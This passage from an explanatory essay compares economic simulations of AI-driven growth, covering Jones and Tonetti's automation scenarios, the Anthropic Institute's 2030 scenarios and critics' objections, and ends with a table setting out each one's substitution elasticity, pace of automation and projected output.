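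Some of this acceleration may not come from the flywheel. To match past data, the simulation starts with an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6% a year, which Jones and Tonetti let fade slowly to zero. Growth rises by only half a percentage point by 2075, so the fading drag could account for much of the rise.

In this scenario, the long-run split of income between labour and capital depends on how many tasks machines can eventually do. Labour eventually gets all the income if 3% of tasks always need people, and capital gets it all if machines can do everything. If the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite disappear, capital's share stays at about 36%. The growth paths look the same for the next 75 years, so neither past data nor the next several decades of growth could show which outcome to expect.

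The faster scenario applies the computer industry's record to the whole economy, so machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March draft, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a possible economy once income is infinite, but growth would be extraordinary well before then.

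Jones's May slides call this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long trend of fitting more transistors on chips. Growth is faster than in the March version, starting at 4.7% and reaching 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040, when income per person is about 3.2 times its old trend. The slides give no σ, but Bayesian Investor, who read a later draft of the paper, reports a value of 0.2. If that value is right, the faster growth must come from other changes in the calibration, because a lower σ on its own would tighten the bottlenecks.

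In this scenario, the simulation begins around 2020, and growth immediately more than doubles because machines everywhere start to improve like computers. US productivity has not accelerated like this, so "2040" is better understood as about twenty years after such a change begins.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends only to 2030. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, whose parent company, Anthropic, sells the AI systems whose effects the paper studies. The economists say the views are their own. They call the results scenarios, attach no probabilities to them, and compare each one with an economy without AI.

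In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, but not electricians or builders. AI can do a task alone or help a worker do it. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for other jobs, mostly in the unaffected occupations, and a software engineer may need a long time to become an electrician. Firms are also slow to cut wages, so some of the fall in demand for cognitive work leads to unemployment rather than lower wages.

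| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Effects on work |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations 34% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group would earn about the same in total. Nearly all of the extra output would go to the owners of capital.

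Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They apply it even to separate performances of the same task. For example, an AI review of any one contract can fully replace a lawyer's. But reviewing one contract a hundred times doesn't make up for leaving another unread, so cheap AI reviews can't fully replace the reviews that people still do.

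Labour's share falls this far even though σ is below one, because machines are taking over new tasks and capital is scarce at first. Firms can't build data centres fast enough to meet demand, so data-centre owners earn high returns. In the long run supply catches up and the gains go to wages, as Simon argued. The paper stops before that happens, and before robots could change physical work, which the model rules out.

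All three scenarios use the same σ, so the difference between 1.6% and 32% comes from their other assumptions: how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms adopt it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

AI's effect on research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in every scenario, because experiments still involve physical work. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

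They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will adopt it. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. The survey can't show whether these public expectations are right, and it did not ask people how easily one task can make up for another.

### What the critics would change

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model would have been familiar a decade ago and leave out what is new about AI. He was responding to the January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040, but most of his objections apply equally to the later versions.

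The model assumes that every new idea improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. In a real economy, an expensive bottleneck would attract inventors, as nursing might in Birch. Past inventors also had reasons to work on bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes some of this effect, but the incentive should get stronger as spending concentrates on fewer tasks.

Coey also doubts that the research parameters will stay the same. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to find. If AI reduced the exponent in the formula for the growth of ideas from three to two, Φ in the slower scenario would rise from 0.95 (the exact value in that calibration) to about 1.4, enough for an eventual explosion even with σ at 0.3. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so in it AI systems can't improve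 themselves faster than they improve the rest of the economy.

He suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. But in this model, machines already replace people perfectly in any task they can do. Digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that today's machines can't, which amounts to assuming faster automation.

His remaining suggestion, which would change the model more, is to let AI help people with tasks it doesn't take over. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine either takes over a task or doesn't help with it. If AI helped people with the bottleneck tasks, as it might help a nurse on a night shift, they could improve at those tasks by more than 0.5% a year. Long-run growth would then be higher even if some tasks always needed people, because growth is limited by how fast people improve at those tasks. Coey accepts that such extensions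 are much easier to propose than to build.

Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the model's pace of automation. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario, because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. By his reading, such robots don't arrive until the 2040s or later in the slower scenario. He also points out that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of tasks had much effect on the economy.

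He also writes that the slow growth comes almost entirely from the low σ rather than the automation rate. The formula for Φ doesn't support this, because raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% a year increases Φ by more than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 does.

Anthropic's study of robots suggests a slower pace for physical work than he expects. Its figure of about 2% of the remaining work each year is close to the slower scenario's 1.7% of all remaining tasks. The critics have a stronger case for office work, where AI has recently improved much faster than the historical record suggests.

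### The case for slow change

Jones uses history to defend the slow pace. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps each of these technologies only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after prototypes completed a 2005 desert race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

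Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but today there are more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so better software made the rest of it more valuable. The example supports a low σ across tasks. It doesn't show how long AI will be unable to do the rest of the job, and Jones expects AI to reduce drivers' wages if it automates everything they do.

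Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. But in his May slides he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect the truth to lie between them.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares these simulations with three from earlier sections. The values of σ measure different things, so 0.5 may not mean the same in every row, and the clearest comparisons are between rows from the same source. Jones and Tonetti's March scenarios share one σ and differ only because of the pace of automation, as do the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In Matthew Barnett's forecasts, the amount of AI is fixed and σ accounts for most of the difference between a threefold gain and a 300-fold one. Forecasts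 for the next few decades therefore differ mostly over how quickly machines take over tasks, while σ matters more for how far output could rise once machines are abundant and people still do some of the work.

| Simulation or forecast | Assumed σ | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern (March) | 0.3 across tasks | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
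| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry (March) | 0.3 across tasks | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Growth near 10% by 2040, and an explosion before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
| Jones, "Moore's Law Everywhere" (May) | 0.2 across tasks, as Bayesian Investor reports | Machines everywhere improve like computers | Growth of 13% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.5 across tasks | Slowest of their three scenarios | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
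| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.5 across tasks | Between the other two | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 0.5 across tasks | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | GDP 32% higher in 2030, growing by 15% a year |
| Bayesian Investor (a forecast without a simulation) | Irrelevant once people are no longer the bottleneck | Robots match people at general work by about 2030 | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |
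| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | 0.6 between intelligence and physical work | AI takes over all intelligence tasks, with fixed AI and physical capital | Output 5.8 times higher |
| Nordhaus | 1.25 between information and labour | No separate tasks; information capital improves by 10% a year | Growth passes 20% a year and goes off the chart after about 70 years |
| Barnett, optimistic | 10 between remote and in-person work | AI multiplies the remote workforce by 1,000 | Output about 300 times higher |
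| Barnett, pessimistic | 0.5 between remote and in-person work | AI multiplies the remote workforce by 1,000 | Output 1.5 to 3 times higher |
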